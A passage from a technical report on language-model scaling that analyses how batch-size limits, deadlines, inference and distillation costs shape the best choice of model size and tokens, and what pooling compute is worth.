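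| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |

Megatron-Turing NLG is the most extreme case. It used nearly 50 per cent more compute than Chinchilla, but according to the loss law, its effective compute was only about a third of the actual amount. Chinchilla beat it on four of five shared tests of common sense and simple reading, by 0.6 points on HellaSwag to 5.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Megatron-Turing NLG was ahead by 0.2 points on the fifth.

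Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this pattern to Kaplan and colleagues' advice and GPT-3's example. The developers were following a mistaken estimate of the best model size, so these models are not evidence that anyone deliberately undertrained a model to get around a batch size limit.

Small models have since been trained on far more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Large models have stayed closer to the optimum. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training, used about 39 tokens per parameter. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 750 billion parameters to bring that ratio down to 20. Leading developers rarely publish both parameter and token counts for their newest models, so it is hard to tell whether any of them now trains near or below 20 tokens per parameter.

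## Choosing model size, tokens and batch under a deadline

Bergsma and colleagues conclude that a developer in a hurry can do best with a model smaller than the compute-optimal size, trained on more tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that, for the same compute and batch size, such an overtrained model has less width to split across chips and needs more sequential steps, which counts against the smaller model. The two analyses differ mainly in their estimates of how much longer a training step takes when the model grows.

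A deadline changes the best choice of model size only when time is scarcer than chips. If a developer has a fixed number of chips and can keep them all busy, training time is proportional to compute, so the compute-optimal model is the fastest way to reach any given loss. Min, who treats chips and time as separate budgets, gives an extreme example of a run limited by time instead. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 214 passes through 10 trillion tokens to get close to its best loss. With batches of 1,536 sequences, the run would occupy only 6,144 H100 chips but last 22.6 years. Min offers this as an illustration, since it is extrapolated from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

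### The argument for a smaller model

Bergsma and colleagues assume that

training time ∝ total FLOP / b = 6NS

Under this assumption, doubling the batch doesn't lengthen a step, because twice as many chips share the work. Doubling the parameters doubles the step time, because the number of chips working on each token stays the same. This describes pure data parallelism, in which extra chips can only hold extra copies of the model. Bergsma and colleagues report that the assumption matches their measured runtimes on Cerebras CS-3 machines, each built around one very large chip.

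Suppose a model with N parameters needs at least D_min tokens to reach a target loss, at a cost of C = 6N × D_min. Training with batch size b raises the cost to C(1 + b/b_crit). A developer willing to spend a larger amount Ĉ can therefore use a batch of

b = (Ĉ/C − 1) × b_crit

Since total compute is now fixed at Ĉ, the run with the largest batch is the fastest. The first factor favours the compute-optimal model, which leaves the most compute to spare. The second favours a smaller model, because it trains on more tokens and the critical batch size grows with tokens. A larger-than-compute-optimal model does worse on both, so it can never be the fastest under this assumption.

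The balance between the two factors depends on the compute budget. The next table gives training times relative to a model of optimal size with the same compute and the same final loss, using the loss fit of Besiroglu and colleagues and a critical batch size that grows as D^0.47.

| Compute allowed (minimum = 1) | Half the optimal size | Optimal size | Twice the optimal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.75 |
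| 4 | 0.89 | 1 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.51 |

The half-size model becomes faster once the developer is willing to spend about 2.4 times the minimum compute.

Bergsma and colleagues did a version of this calculation for a loss of 2.6. They compared models ranging from 150 million parameters, trained on 600 tokens per parameter, to 2.1 billion parameters, trained on 2 tokens per parameter. Some of the overtrained models offered the best available combination of time and compute, but none of the undertrained ones did. This matched actual runs at large batch sizes, where models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter took less time and less compute than models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

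Large batches also complicate the meaning of "overtrained". With a batch size of three times b_crit, a run needs four times its minimum number of tokens to reach a given loss. A model that would need 20 tokens per parameter with small batches therefore needs 80, although its size is still compute-optimal for that loss. Bergsma and colleagues find that, under their assumption about time, stopping a large-batch run at 20 tokens per parameter is always inefficient.

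### How step time changes the answer

Bergsma and colleagues also considered the opposite extreme, in which chips do all the arithmetic for a token at once and training time depends only on the number of steps. Large undertrained models then train fastest, though they use more compute. Real models fall between the two extremes because their layers have to run in order, and Bergsma and colleagues suggest adding depth to the formula.

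The depth rule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted makes this possible. At the edge of efficient operation, the number of usable chips grows with bN/L_layers and the arithmetic per step grows with bN, so step time grows only with the number of layers. The minimum step time set by latency also grows only with the number of layers. If the number of layers grows as N^0.27, the shortest step time does too.

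The next table compares the three assumptions at equal loss. It uses the token savings given earlier and keeps the batch at the same fraction of the critical batch size, which scales as D^0.47. All values are relative to the compute-optimal model.

| Model size | Batch size | Time if steps take equally long | Time if steps lengthen with depth | Time if steps lengthen in proportion to N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
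| 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.63 | 1.35 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 5.16 |

Doubling the model's size would change a three-month run to 68 days, 82 days or four and a half months, depending on the assumption. If step time grows in proportion to model size, the doubled model uses 0.77 times as many chips as the optimal one, and the half-size model uses 1.54 times as many.

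Near the optimal size, a model with 1 per cent more parameters (N) needs 1 per cent fewer tokens. The critical batch also shrinks, by 0.47 per cent, so the number of steps falls by 0.53 per cent. A slightly larger model therefore trains faster if step time grows more slowly than N^0.53, and a slightly smaller one trains faster if it grows more quickly. This threshold doesn't depend on the coefficients of the loss law.

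Under the depth rule, training a model larger than the compute-optimal size saves a modest amount of time. The fastest model is about three times that size and takes 11 per cent less time, but uses 37 per cent more compute. When step time is instead proportional to N, the fastest model is a little under half the compute-optimal size and takes 19 per cent less time, but uses 32 per cent more compute.

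The break-even point depends on how the critical batch size scales. If it depends only on loss, as Kaplan and colleagues held, models of every size can use the same batch at equal loss, and the break-even point rises to N^1. A smaller model then gains nothing even under the time formula of Bergsma and colleagues, because training time is proportional to compute. The same would be true if the critical batch size stopped growing, as the measurements on OLMo hint. Overtraining therefore saves time only if large models have slow steps and the critical batch size keeps growing with tokens.

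Bergsma and colleagues trained two models that show how much the choice of time formula matters. The 266-million-parameter model has 32 narrow layers, and the 610-million-parameter model has 10 wide ones. At the same batch size, the smaller model takes 1.75 times as many steps. If step time is proportional to parameter count, it finishes in 24 per cent less time than the larger model. If step time is proportional to the number of layers, it takes 5.6 times as long as the larger model.

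Min's simulated step times give a rough estimate of the exponent for H100 clusters. Between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, step time grows as N^0.24 for the fastest layouts and as N^0.33 for the most efficient ones. Both exponents are well below 0.53, but the growth is uneven. For the fastest layouts, step time grows roughly as N^0.6 from 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, then barely changes up to 70 billion.

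### Combining a larger model with a larger batch

A developer with spare chips can also keep the model the same size and raise the batch size past the critical batch size. They can use the trade-off formula and the loss law together to work out how to divide chips between a larger model and a larger batch.

Suppose the deadline fixes the number of steps S and the time per step. The number of chips then fixes the product Nb, so a 1 per cent larger batch means 1 per cent fewer parameters. As before, the useful tokens are

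D_eff = Sb/(1 + b/b_crit)

They grow by only 1/(1 + b/b_crit) per cent for each 1 per cent increase in b. At the best split, the resulting fall in the token penalty equals the rise in the parameter penalty:

αA/N^α = [βG/D_eff^β] / (1 + b/b_crit)

This is the compute-optimal condition with a discount on the value of extra tokens. The discount grows smoothly with batch size and reaches 50 per cent at b_crit, so there is no batch size at which a developer should suddenly switch from adding tokens to adding parameters.

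The table below applies the rule to a run of 800,000 steps, with b_crit fixed at 315 million tokens, the value Zhang and colleagues' law implies for the reference run.

| Compute (10^27 FLOP) | Parameters | Batch size (tokens) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 trillion | 55 million | 11.5 |
| 2 | 5.7 trillion | 73 million | 10.3 |
| 4 | 8.6 trillion | 97 million | 9.1 |
| 10 | 14.9 trillion | 140 million | 7.5 |
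| 100 | 65 trillion | 319 million | 3.9 |

With ten times the compute, the best plan has 3.9 times as many parameters and a batch 2.6 times as large. Without a batch limit, both would grow by a factor of about three. The batch reaches the critical batch size, b_crit, only at a hundred times the reference compute.

The next table compares the effective compute that a developer with a second cluster would get from the mix and from each of the two simpler choices. All three start from the reference run, which has 3.3 trillion parameters and a batch of 63 million tokens. The last column shows a more pessimistic case, in which b_crit itself is only 63 million tokens.

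| Use of the second cluster | Effective compute if b_crit is 315 million (10^27 FLOP) | Effective compute if b_crit is 63 million (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Double the batch | 1.41 | 0.66 |
| Double the parameters | 1.56 | 0.84 |
| Best mix | 1.58 | 0.86 |

Doubling the parameters is almost as good as the best mix in both cases, so the developer doesn't need to know b_crit precisely. Doubling the batch is a reasonable second choice if b_crit is 315 million, but a poor one if it is 63 million. In the pessimistic case, the best mix has 8 trillion parameters and a slightly smaller batch than the reference run, because a batch of 63 million is already too large for the budget.

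Schaipp's law is a partial check because it has separate terms for batch size and steps. When the number of steps is fixed, its exponents split extra compute almost equally between parameters and batch size, with parameters growing as C^0.51. The law therefore supports increasing both, but not favoring parameters more as compute grows. This is weak evidence about the exact split because Schaipp warns against using the law to choose model size.

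#### When the critical batch size grows

The rule above treats b_crit as a constant. If b_crit instead grows with useful tokens as D_eff^0.47, a larger batch raises b_crit somewhat, because it adds useful tokens. The divisor 1 + b/b_crit then becomes 1 + 0.53b/b_crit, and the discount at b_crit is 35 per cent instead of 50. For ten times the reference compute, the best plan changes from 14.9 trillion parameters and a batch of 140 million tokens to 11.9 trillion parameters and a batch of 176 million tokens.

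The rule also extends to steps that lengthen as the model grows. If step time grows as N^s, the best combination for reaching a given loss satisfies

αA/N^α = [βG/D_eff^β] × (1 + s × b/b_crit) / (1 + 0.53 × b/b_crit)

Saving 1 per cent of the training time with a larger batch takes b/b_crit per cent more compute, where b is the batch size and b_crit is the critical batch size. That is 0.2 per cent at a fifth of b_crit and 2 per cent at twice b_crit. Changing the model's size takes almost no extra compute near the compute-optimal size, but the extra compute grows as the size moves further from it. A developer should use both methods until saving another 1 per cent of the time would take the same extra compute either way.

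| Batch size (b_crit = 1) | Best model size if steps take equally long | Best model size if steps lengthen with depth | Best model size if steps lengthen in proportion to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.31 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 11 | 1.99 | 0.54 |

Model sizes in this table are relative to the compute-optimal model for the same loss. A developer who is in enough of a hurry to train at b_crit should nearly double the model size if that doesn't increase step time. If step time grows with depth, the model should be only about 30 per cent larger, and most of the time savings should come from the batch size. If step time grows in proportion to N, the model should be 30 per cent smaller.

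#### Varying the batch during the run

A developer can also get more from a given number of steps by changing the batch size as training proceeds. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, derived the best schedule from a theory of how gradient noise affects the final loss. If η_t is the learning rate at step t, the batch at that step should be proportional to

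η_t / √(sum of the learning rates from step t to the end)

The best batch-size schedule depends on the shape of the learning-rate curve but not on model size. If the learning rate stays constant for 90 per cent of the run and then falls steadily to zero, the best schedule starts the batch at about half its average size, increases it to 2.3 times the average by the start of the decline, and keeps it there. Compared with a constant batch for the same steps and tokens, this reduces the part of the loss due to gradient noise by 23 per cent, as much as making the constant batch 30 per cent larger would. If the learning rate falls linearly throughout the run, a constant batch is best.

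In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that such schedules improved compute efficiency by 15 per cent for dense models and 6 per cent for sparse ones. As with the schedule tested on OLMo, many chips would be underused early on. If step time stays constant, a cluster large enough for the final phase would be more than three-quarters idle at the start. Li and colleagues show how their theory can account for wall-clock time, but the schedules they tested assume a fixed budget of data or compute.

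### Fast and slow links

With ample chips and fast links between them, step time can stay nearly constant if the developer only widens the model and the network can carry the extra traffic from splitting wider layers. If the developer also adds layers in the usual proportion, step time is more likely to grow with depth. Both cases favour a model larger than the compute-optimal one, though the second saves little time. The comparison assumes that the developer has already made each model's steps as short as is practical.

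The time formula of Bergsma and colleagues fits a developer whose chips are in separate groups joined by slow links. Each group trains a whole copy of the model, because splitting layers between groups would require too much communication. With a larger model, each group takes proportionally longer to process its share of the batch, and adding another group doesn't help. The same applies within one datacentre if fast links connect only small groups of chips.

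Slow links are a second reason to prefer a smaller model. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's accounting, each copy in a large data-parallel run must receive about two numbers per parameter at every step. For the reference model at 16-bit precision, that is about 13 terabytes, which would require a link of more than 10 terabits per second to each site to transfer within a 10-second step. Total traffic over the run is proportional to N × S, as is the time in Bergsma's formula. At equal loss, the half-size model therefore needs 18 per cent less communication, and the double-size model needs 49 per cent more.

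Developers can reduce this traffic by combining the copies less often. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) studied DiLoCo, a method in which each copy trains separately for a number of steps, usually 30 in their experiments. The copies then average their parameter changes, and a second optimizer uses the average to update a shared model. Exchanging data once every 30 steps would cut the link speed needed for the reference model to about 350 gigabits per second.

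Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism, using the same number of tokens for both.

| Parameters | Ordinary loss | Change with 2 copies | Change with 4 copies | Change with 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty for using more copies shrinks as models grow. In tests with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo reached a lower loss than ordinary training with less than a hundredth of the communication. It also tolerated larger batches, even with a single copy, which doesn't reduce communication. A developer with fast links might therefore use the single-copy version to raise the batch size limit before enlarging the model.

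These experiments don't show whether a larger or smaller model is better for DiLoCo under a deadline. Charles and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter in almost all their runs, so parameters and tokens grew together, and growth in either could explain why the penalty shrank. Min tried DiLoCo on repeated text, hoping to combine large batches with the benefits of small ones, and found no clear or consistent improvement.

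## What a larger model costs after training

The calculations so far cover only training, but a larger model also needs more compute each time someone uses it. A dense model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate one token. A model four times as large therefore produces about a quarter as many tokens on the same chips.

Memory adds to the cost. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. At 8-bit precision, one copy of the reference model fills 3.3 terabytes, and doubling the model's size doubles that. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that chips may achieve as little as 1 per cent of their peak speed when generating text, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in training.

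### Lifetime cost

Sardana and colleagues look for the model that reaches a chosen loss at the lowest total cost of training and use:

lifetime compute = 6N × D_train + 2N × D_inference

D_inference is the number of tokens the model will process for its users. If it is three times the number of training tokens, serving them takes as much compute as training the model.

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. The developer can instead train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.1 times as much text, according to Sardana, Portes and Doubov in *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?* Training then takes about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP more, but use takes 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP less, a net saving of 17 per cent of lifetime compute. This calculation uses the original Chinchilla coefficients. With the coefficients of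 Besiroglu and colleagues, the same swap saves about 28 per cent, because the 13-billion-parameter model needs less training and use makes up more of its total.

The next table applies the formula to models that reach the same loss, using the fit of Besiroglu and colleagues. Lifetime compute is relative to the model that takes the least compute to train.

| Tokens in use (optimal training tokens = 1) | Half the size | Twice the size | Four times the size |
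|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.18 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.57 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1.80 | 3.44 |

The half-size model becomes cheaper once use exceeds about 1.6 times the training tokens. Popular models pass that point quickly. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimates that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, a model would process the reference run's 50 trillion training tokens in under three days. This explains why developers overtrain the models they offer to the public.

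Counting money instead of operations can strengthen the case for a smaller model. If a model will process 2 trillion tokens after training, a compute-optimal model of 70 billion parameters needs only 1.3 per cent more total compute than the equally good model that needs the least. But Sardana and colleagues calculate that it costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest equally good model. They assume 1 per cent utilization during generation. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 30 per cent for OpenAI, which would narrow the gap.

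The formula supports shrinking a model only up to a point. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and loss kept falling as that ratio rose. But scaling laws fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much the longest runs would gain from the extra tokens.

### Several attempts at each problem

Many systems now generate several answers to a problem and keep the best. A smaller model can make more attempts for the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add this to the loss law. With m attempts per problem, their Train-to-Test law is

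L = E + A/N^α + G/D^β + H/m^γ

where H and γ are fitted constants and L now measures failure on a task. If the budget for each problem is fixed, m is proportional to 1/N, so the last term grows with model size. At the best size,

αA/N^α = βG/D^β + γH/m^γ

This is the compute-optimal condition with an extra term on the right. The parameter penalty has to be larger to balance that term, so the model has to be smaller.

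Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They also compared models that were each trained with 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP and given the same compute for their attempts. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter, and it succeeded on 49.9 per cent of problems with 27 attempts. The best compute-optimal model, which had 455 million parameters and about two attempts, succeeded on 27.3 per cent. The overtrained models also did better on the other seven tasks and on all three tasks tested after fine-tuning.

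The comparison counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes that correct answers can be recognised without extra work. It also uses simple tasks. When success is rare, the chance of at least one success is roughly the number of attempts times the chance per attempt. With a twelfth as many attempts, the larger LAMBADA model would need to succeed about 12 times as often per attempt to match the smaller one. That is unlikely on easy problems but quite possible on hard ones that the smaller model almost never solves.

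### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems, a checker or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A larger model therefore needs more compute both to generate the training data and to learn from it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which some chips generate attempts while others update the parameters. It reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, so RL compute is no longer a small addition to pretraining.

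*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the compute budget among generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. At a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer attempts and fewer updates. The models tested had only 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and the best division changed with the scoring method.

Larger models can still make better use of RL compute. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At equal RL compute, larger models generally made fewer errors and improved faster, but the advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one early on because it could take more steps with the same compute. Khatri and colleagues also found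 that a larger sparse model had a higher projected performance limit than a dense model with 8 billion parameters.

Neither result settles the question for an undertrained model, because the larger models in these experiments started out more capable and the comparisons leave out their pretraining compute. A model twice the optimal size for its loss uses twice the compute for every attempt, but it doesn't start out more capable than an optimally sized model with the same loss. Its extra parameters might still help it learn, but none of these studies compared models of different sizes at equal pretraining loss.

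Surplus chips can generate more attempts in parallel, but *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the sampling budget and then levels off.

### The number of AI workers

Model size also determines how many copies a developer can run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day. It put GPT-5 at 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters and considered how many tokens it would take to match a human worker's daily output. It estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent range of 400,000 to 300 million.

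The median figures imply about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day. At that rate, the same chips could run about 560,000 workers using the dense reference model, or 280,000 using a model twice the size. Most of this fall would happen even without undertraining, because the compute-optimal model for the doubled budget, with 4.7 trillion parameters, would give about 390,000 workers. Choosing the undertrained model instead would reduce effective compute by 4 per cent but the number of workers by nearly 30 per cent.

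A developer may accept running fewer copies of a larger model if each copy can do more or needs fewer tokens for a task. The trade-off is harder if the developer also wants the copies to run fast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which a leading company uses 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Running the same number of copies of a model four times as large at the same speed would take 24 per cent.

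### Compressing the large model

A developer can compress a model after training and before serving it. In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) proposed training a very large model, stopping early and then compressing it. They also advised raising the batch size to the critical region before enlarging the model.

They trained versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, for about 12 days each and fine-tuned them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then compressed the models by storing each parameter with fewer bits (quantization) and setting the smallest parameters to zero (pruning). At most memory limits, a large model compressed heavily was more accurate than a small one compressed lightly. Stopping training early made little difference to how much accuracy the models lost when stored at 4 bits, which is encouraging for undertrained models.

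The gain would probably be smaller today. Pruning 30 to 40 per cent of the parameters and storing the rest in 6 to 8 bits worked particularly well in their tests, cutting memory by more than 80 per cent compared with the 32-bit original. But a developer can store a small model in 8 bits too, and against that baseline the cut is only 30 to 55 per cent, which at best roughly offsets one doubling in size. How much pruning speeds up a model also depends heavily on the hardware.

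### Using the large model as a teacher

Distillation goes further by training a separate, smaller model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger teacher assigns to each possible next token. Li and colleagues avoided it because of its cost. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, count that cost in three parts, which for dense models come to roughly

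6N_S × D_S + 2N_T × D_S + 6N_T × D_T

S stands for student and T for teacher. The terms are the compute used to train the student, run the teacher on the student's text and train the teacher. Using a teacher three times the size of its student therefore doubles the compute for the student's run, even if the teacher already exists.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, spending all the compute on ordinary training gives a better student. Distillation is more efficient when the teacher already exists or has other uses, until ordinary training catches up at an amount of student compute that grows with the student's size.

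They also found that the teacher's size and training tokens affect the student only through the teacher's loss. An undertrained teacher should therefore be as useful as a balanced one with the same loss, though more expensive to run. When a developer pays for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. That is a reason not to build an oversized model purely to teach, unless the chips would otherwise be idle.

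A better teacher can also produce a worse student, because the teacher's predictions are too hard for the student to imitate. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) tested 24 teachers on a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens. Without a teacher, the student's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was 12.2. In the table, the share of the lead kept is the reduction in the student's loss from using a teacher, divided by the original gap in loss between student and teacher, calculated from the published perplexities.

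| Teacher | Tokens per parameter | Teacher's perplexity | Fall in student's perplexity | Share of lead kept | Gain on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 176 | 10.2 | 3.3% | 19% | 4.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | 4 | 10.0 | 3.2% | 16% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 79 | 8.3 | 4.3% | 11% | 3.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 38 | 6.8 | 4.0% | 7% | 2.8% |

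The results for the first two teachers support the claim that only the teacher's loss matters. One is heavily overtrained and the other heavily undertrained, but they have similar perplexity and helped the student about equally on these measures. But on text unlike the training data, the undertrained teacher helped less, lowering the student's perplexity by 5.4 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent for the overtrained teacher.

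The student gained very little of the strongest teacher's lead. Judging by the ordinary runs in the same study, it could have made the same 4 per cent improvement by training on roughly 40 per cent more tokens. Running the 8-billion-parameter teacher adds about 157 per cent to the student's training compute. Distillation therefore used more compute than training on the extra tokens would have, but it needs no extra training steps, and chips can run a finished teacher over the text in advance. A developer with idle chips and little time might still prefer it.

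Distillation can also transfer skills learned through RL. In the on-policy version, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores each token. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested this on mathematics problems with models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The smallest student reached 40.8 per cent accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but 37.7 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter one. In general, a larger teacher helped only until it was about the student's size.

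Small teachers could also improve larger students. A developer could therefore do the RL on a small model, where each attempt takes less compute, and transfer the result to the oversized one. This loses some of the benefit, since the 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7 per cent with the smallest teacher and 87.3 per cent with a teacher of its own size.

### Which uses justify the extra size

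Doubling the size of the reference model adds 6.6 × 10^12 operations for every token it processes. The next table compares this extra compute with the 10^27 FLOP of the original training run.

| Use of the doubled model | Tokens | Extra compute (original training run = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public service on the scale of GPT-5 | 19 trillion a day | 13% a day |
| 100,000 AI workers | 0.27 trillion a day | 0.2% a day |
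| Teacher for one student | 50 trillion in total | 33% once |

In mass use, the extra cost would reach that of the original training run in about eight days. With 100,000 workers, it would take about a year and a half. An oversized model therefore makes most sense for a limited number of valuable problems, particularly ones that a smaller model can't solve even with many attempts. It can also make sense for teaching smaller models, if its cost is spread over several of them or over other uses. For a public service, the developer would usually do better to offer a smaller model that has been distilled or trained for longer.

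## How larger models change the payoff from consolidating compute

Consolidation means combining many actors' compute in a single training run. Companies could do this by merging or renting each other's chips, and a government could do it by setting up a national project. If the batch size limit means a run can use the extra chips only by training a larger model, the payoff from consolidation depends on how much better that model would be.

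### Ten times the compute on the same tokens

Suppose an actor multiplies its compute by k and keeps the same deadline. If the extra chips sit idle, its effective compute doesn't change. If nothing limits batch size or step time, it can train a compute-optimal model with k times the compute, and its effective compute rises by a factor of k. In the intermediate case, it puts all the extra compute into parameters and trains on the same tokens as before.

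For a run that starts at the compute-optimal point, the fit of Besiroglu and colleagues puts the reducible loss with k times the parameters at

R = 0.513 × k^−0.3478 + 0.487

times its original value. Since reducible loss falls as C^−0.178 along the compute-optimal path, a compute-optimal run would need R^−5.61 times the original compute to do as well.

When k = 10, the parameter penalty is multiplied by 10^−0.3478, or 0.449, and falls from 0.513 to 0.230. The token penalty stays at 0.487, so the total is 0.718, and 0.718^−5.61 is about 6.4. Ten times the compute is therefore equivalent to about a 6.4-fold increase, nearly two-thirds of the tenfold increase it would provide without the limit.

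The next table repeats the calculation for other values of k. The parameter counts are for the reference run, which has 3.3 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. The last column uses the exponents Schaipp found by fitting the ordinary loss law to a different set of training runs.

| Compute (k) | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Effective compute if α = 0.348, β = 0.366 | Effective compute if α = 0.166, β = 0.336 |
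|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.9 trillion | 5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 33 trillion | 1.5 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 99 trillion | 0.5 | 12 | 21 |
| 100 | 330 trillion | 0.15 | 19 | 54 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 56 | about 21,000 |

Effective compute has a ceiling because extra parameters can remove only the parameter penalty. Once that is gone, the model still has the whole token penalty, and a compute-optimal run with enough compute can match the remaining loss. In general, the ceiling is

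(1 + β/α)^(1/α + 1/β)

The two ceilings are far apart for two reasons. With the second set of exponents, the parameter penalty is 67 per cent of the reducible loss, so a larger model can remove more of that loss. Loss also falls more slowly with compute, as C^−0.111, so a compute-optimal run needs much more compute to match any given reduction. Schaipp found that the estimated effect of model size differed considerably between two sets of training runs, which is a good reason not to trust either ceiling.

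The height of the ceiling hardly matters in practice, because even getting halfway to the lower ceiling would take about 400 times the original compute. The fits agree much better at realistic values of k, and the value of ten times the compute is between 6.3 and 8.6 under all five sets of exponents compared earlier.

The rate at which returns diminish as compute grows matters more. With the first set of exponents, adding 1 per cent more chips raises effective compute by 1 per cent at the start, 0.63 per cent at ten times the starting compute and 0.34 per cent at a hundred times.

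The lower rows of the table are also the least reliable. At ten times the compute, the reference model would have about as few tokens per parameter as GPT-3. Beyond about 40 times, it would have fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and in that range some of the Chinchilla experiments had far higher losses than the scaling law predicts. The true value of a hundredfold increase could therefore be well below 19.

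### Other starting points and batch rules

Using pooled chips only to add parameters is rarely best, because a somewhat larger batch usually still helps. The earlier rule for combining more parameters with a larger batch gives the best mix for a run of 800,000 steps with a critical batch size of 315 million tokens. With ten times the compute, the mix is worth 7.6 times what the reference run achieves, compared with 6.0 times for parameters alone. The 6.0 is lower than the 6.4 above because the reference run's batch already wastes some tokens. With a hundred times the compute, the mix is worth 43 times what the reference run achieves, compared with 17 times for parameters alone.

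The result also depends on what sets the batch size limit. Under the scaling laws of Zhang and colleagues and Bergsma and colleagues, the limit depends on the number of training tokens, so enlarging the model doesn't raise it. If the limit is instead inversely proportional to reducible loss, ten times the compute would allow a batch 1.46 times as large and a model 6.9 times as large.

A run that starts with an overtrained model gains even more. Suppose a developer trains a model of 0.83 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, or about 60 tokens per parameter. That model is a quarter of the compute-optimal size for that many tokens. The first fourfold increase in its size, which brings it to the compute-optimal ratio, multiplies effective compute by 4.7.

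| Compute (k) | Compute-optimal start, fixed tokens | Compute-optimal start, batch limit rises as loss falls | Overtrained start, fixed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 11 |
| 30 | 12 | 19 | 25 |
| 100 | 19 | 43 | 51 |
| Unlimited | 56 | about 580 | about 260 |

When the original model was overtrained, moving to a larger model can yield a gain greater than the increase in compute, because the original was smaller than the best model for its training budget. But the larger model costs more to run, which removes the saving that justified overtraining.

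Actual models differ widely in how much larger they could have been before reaching the compute-optimal size for their training text. By the same fit, the largest Llama 3 model could have been about 2.4 times as large, and the 8-billion-parameter version more than a hundred times as large. An actor that pools compute to build the most capable model possible would probably start from something like the largest Llama 3 model, since developers overtrain their largest models less.

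#### A longer deadline

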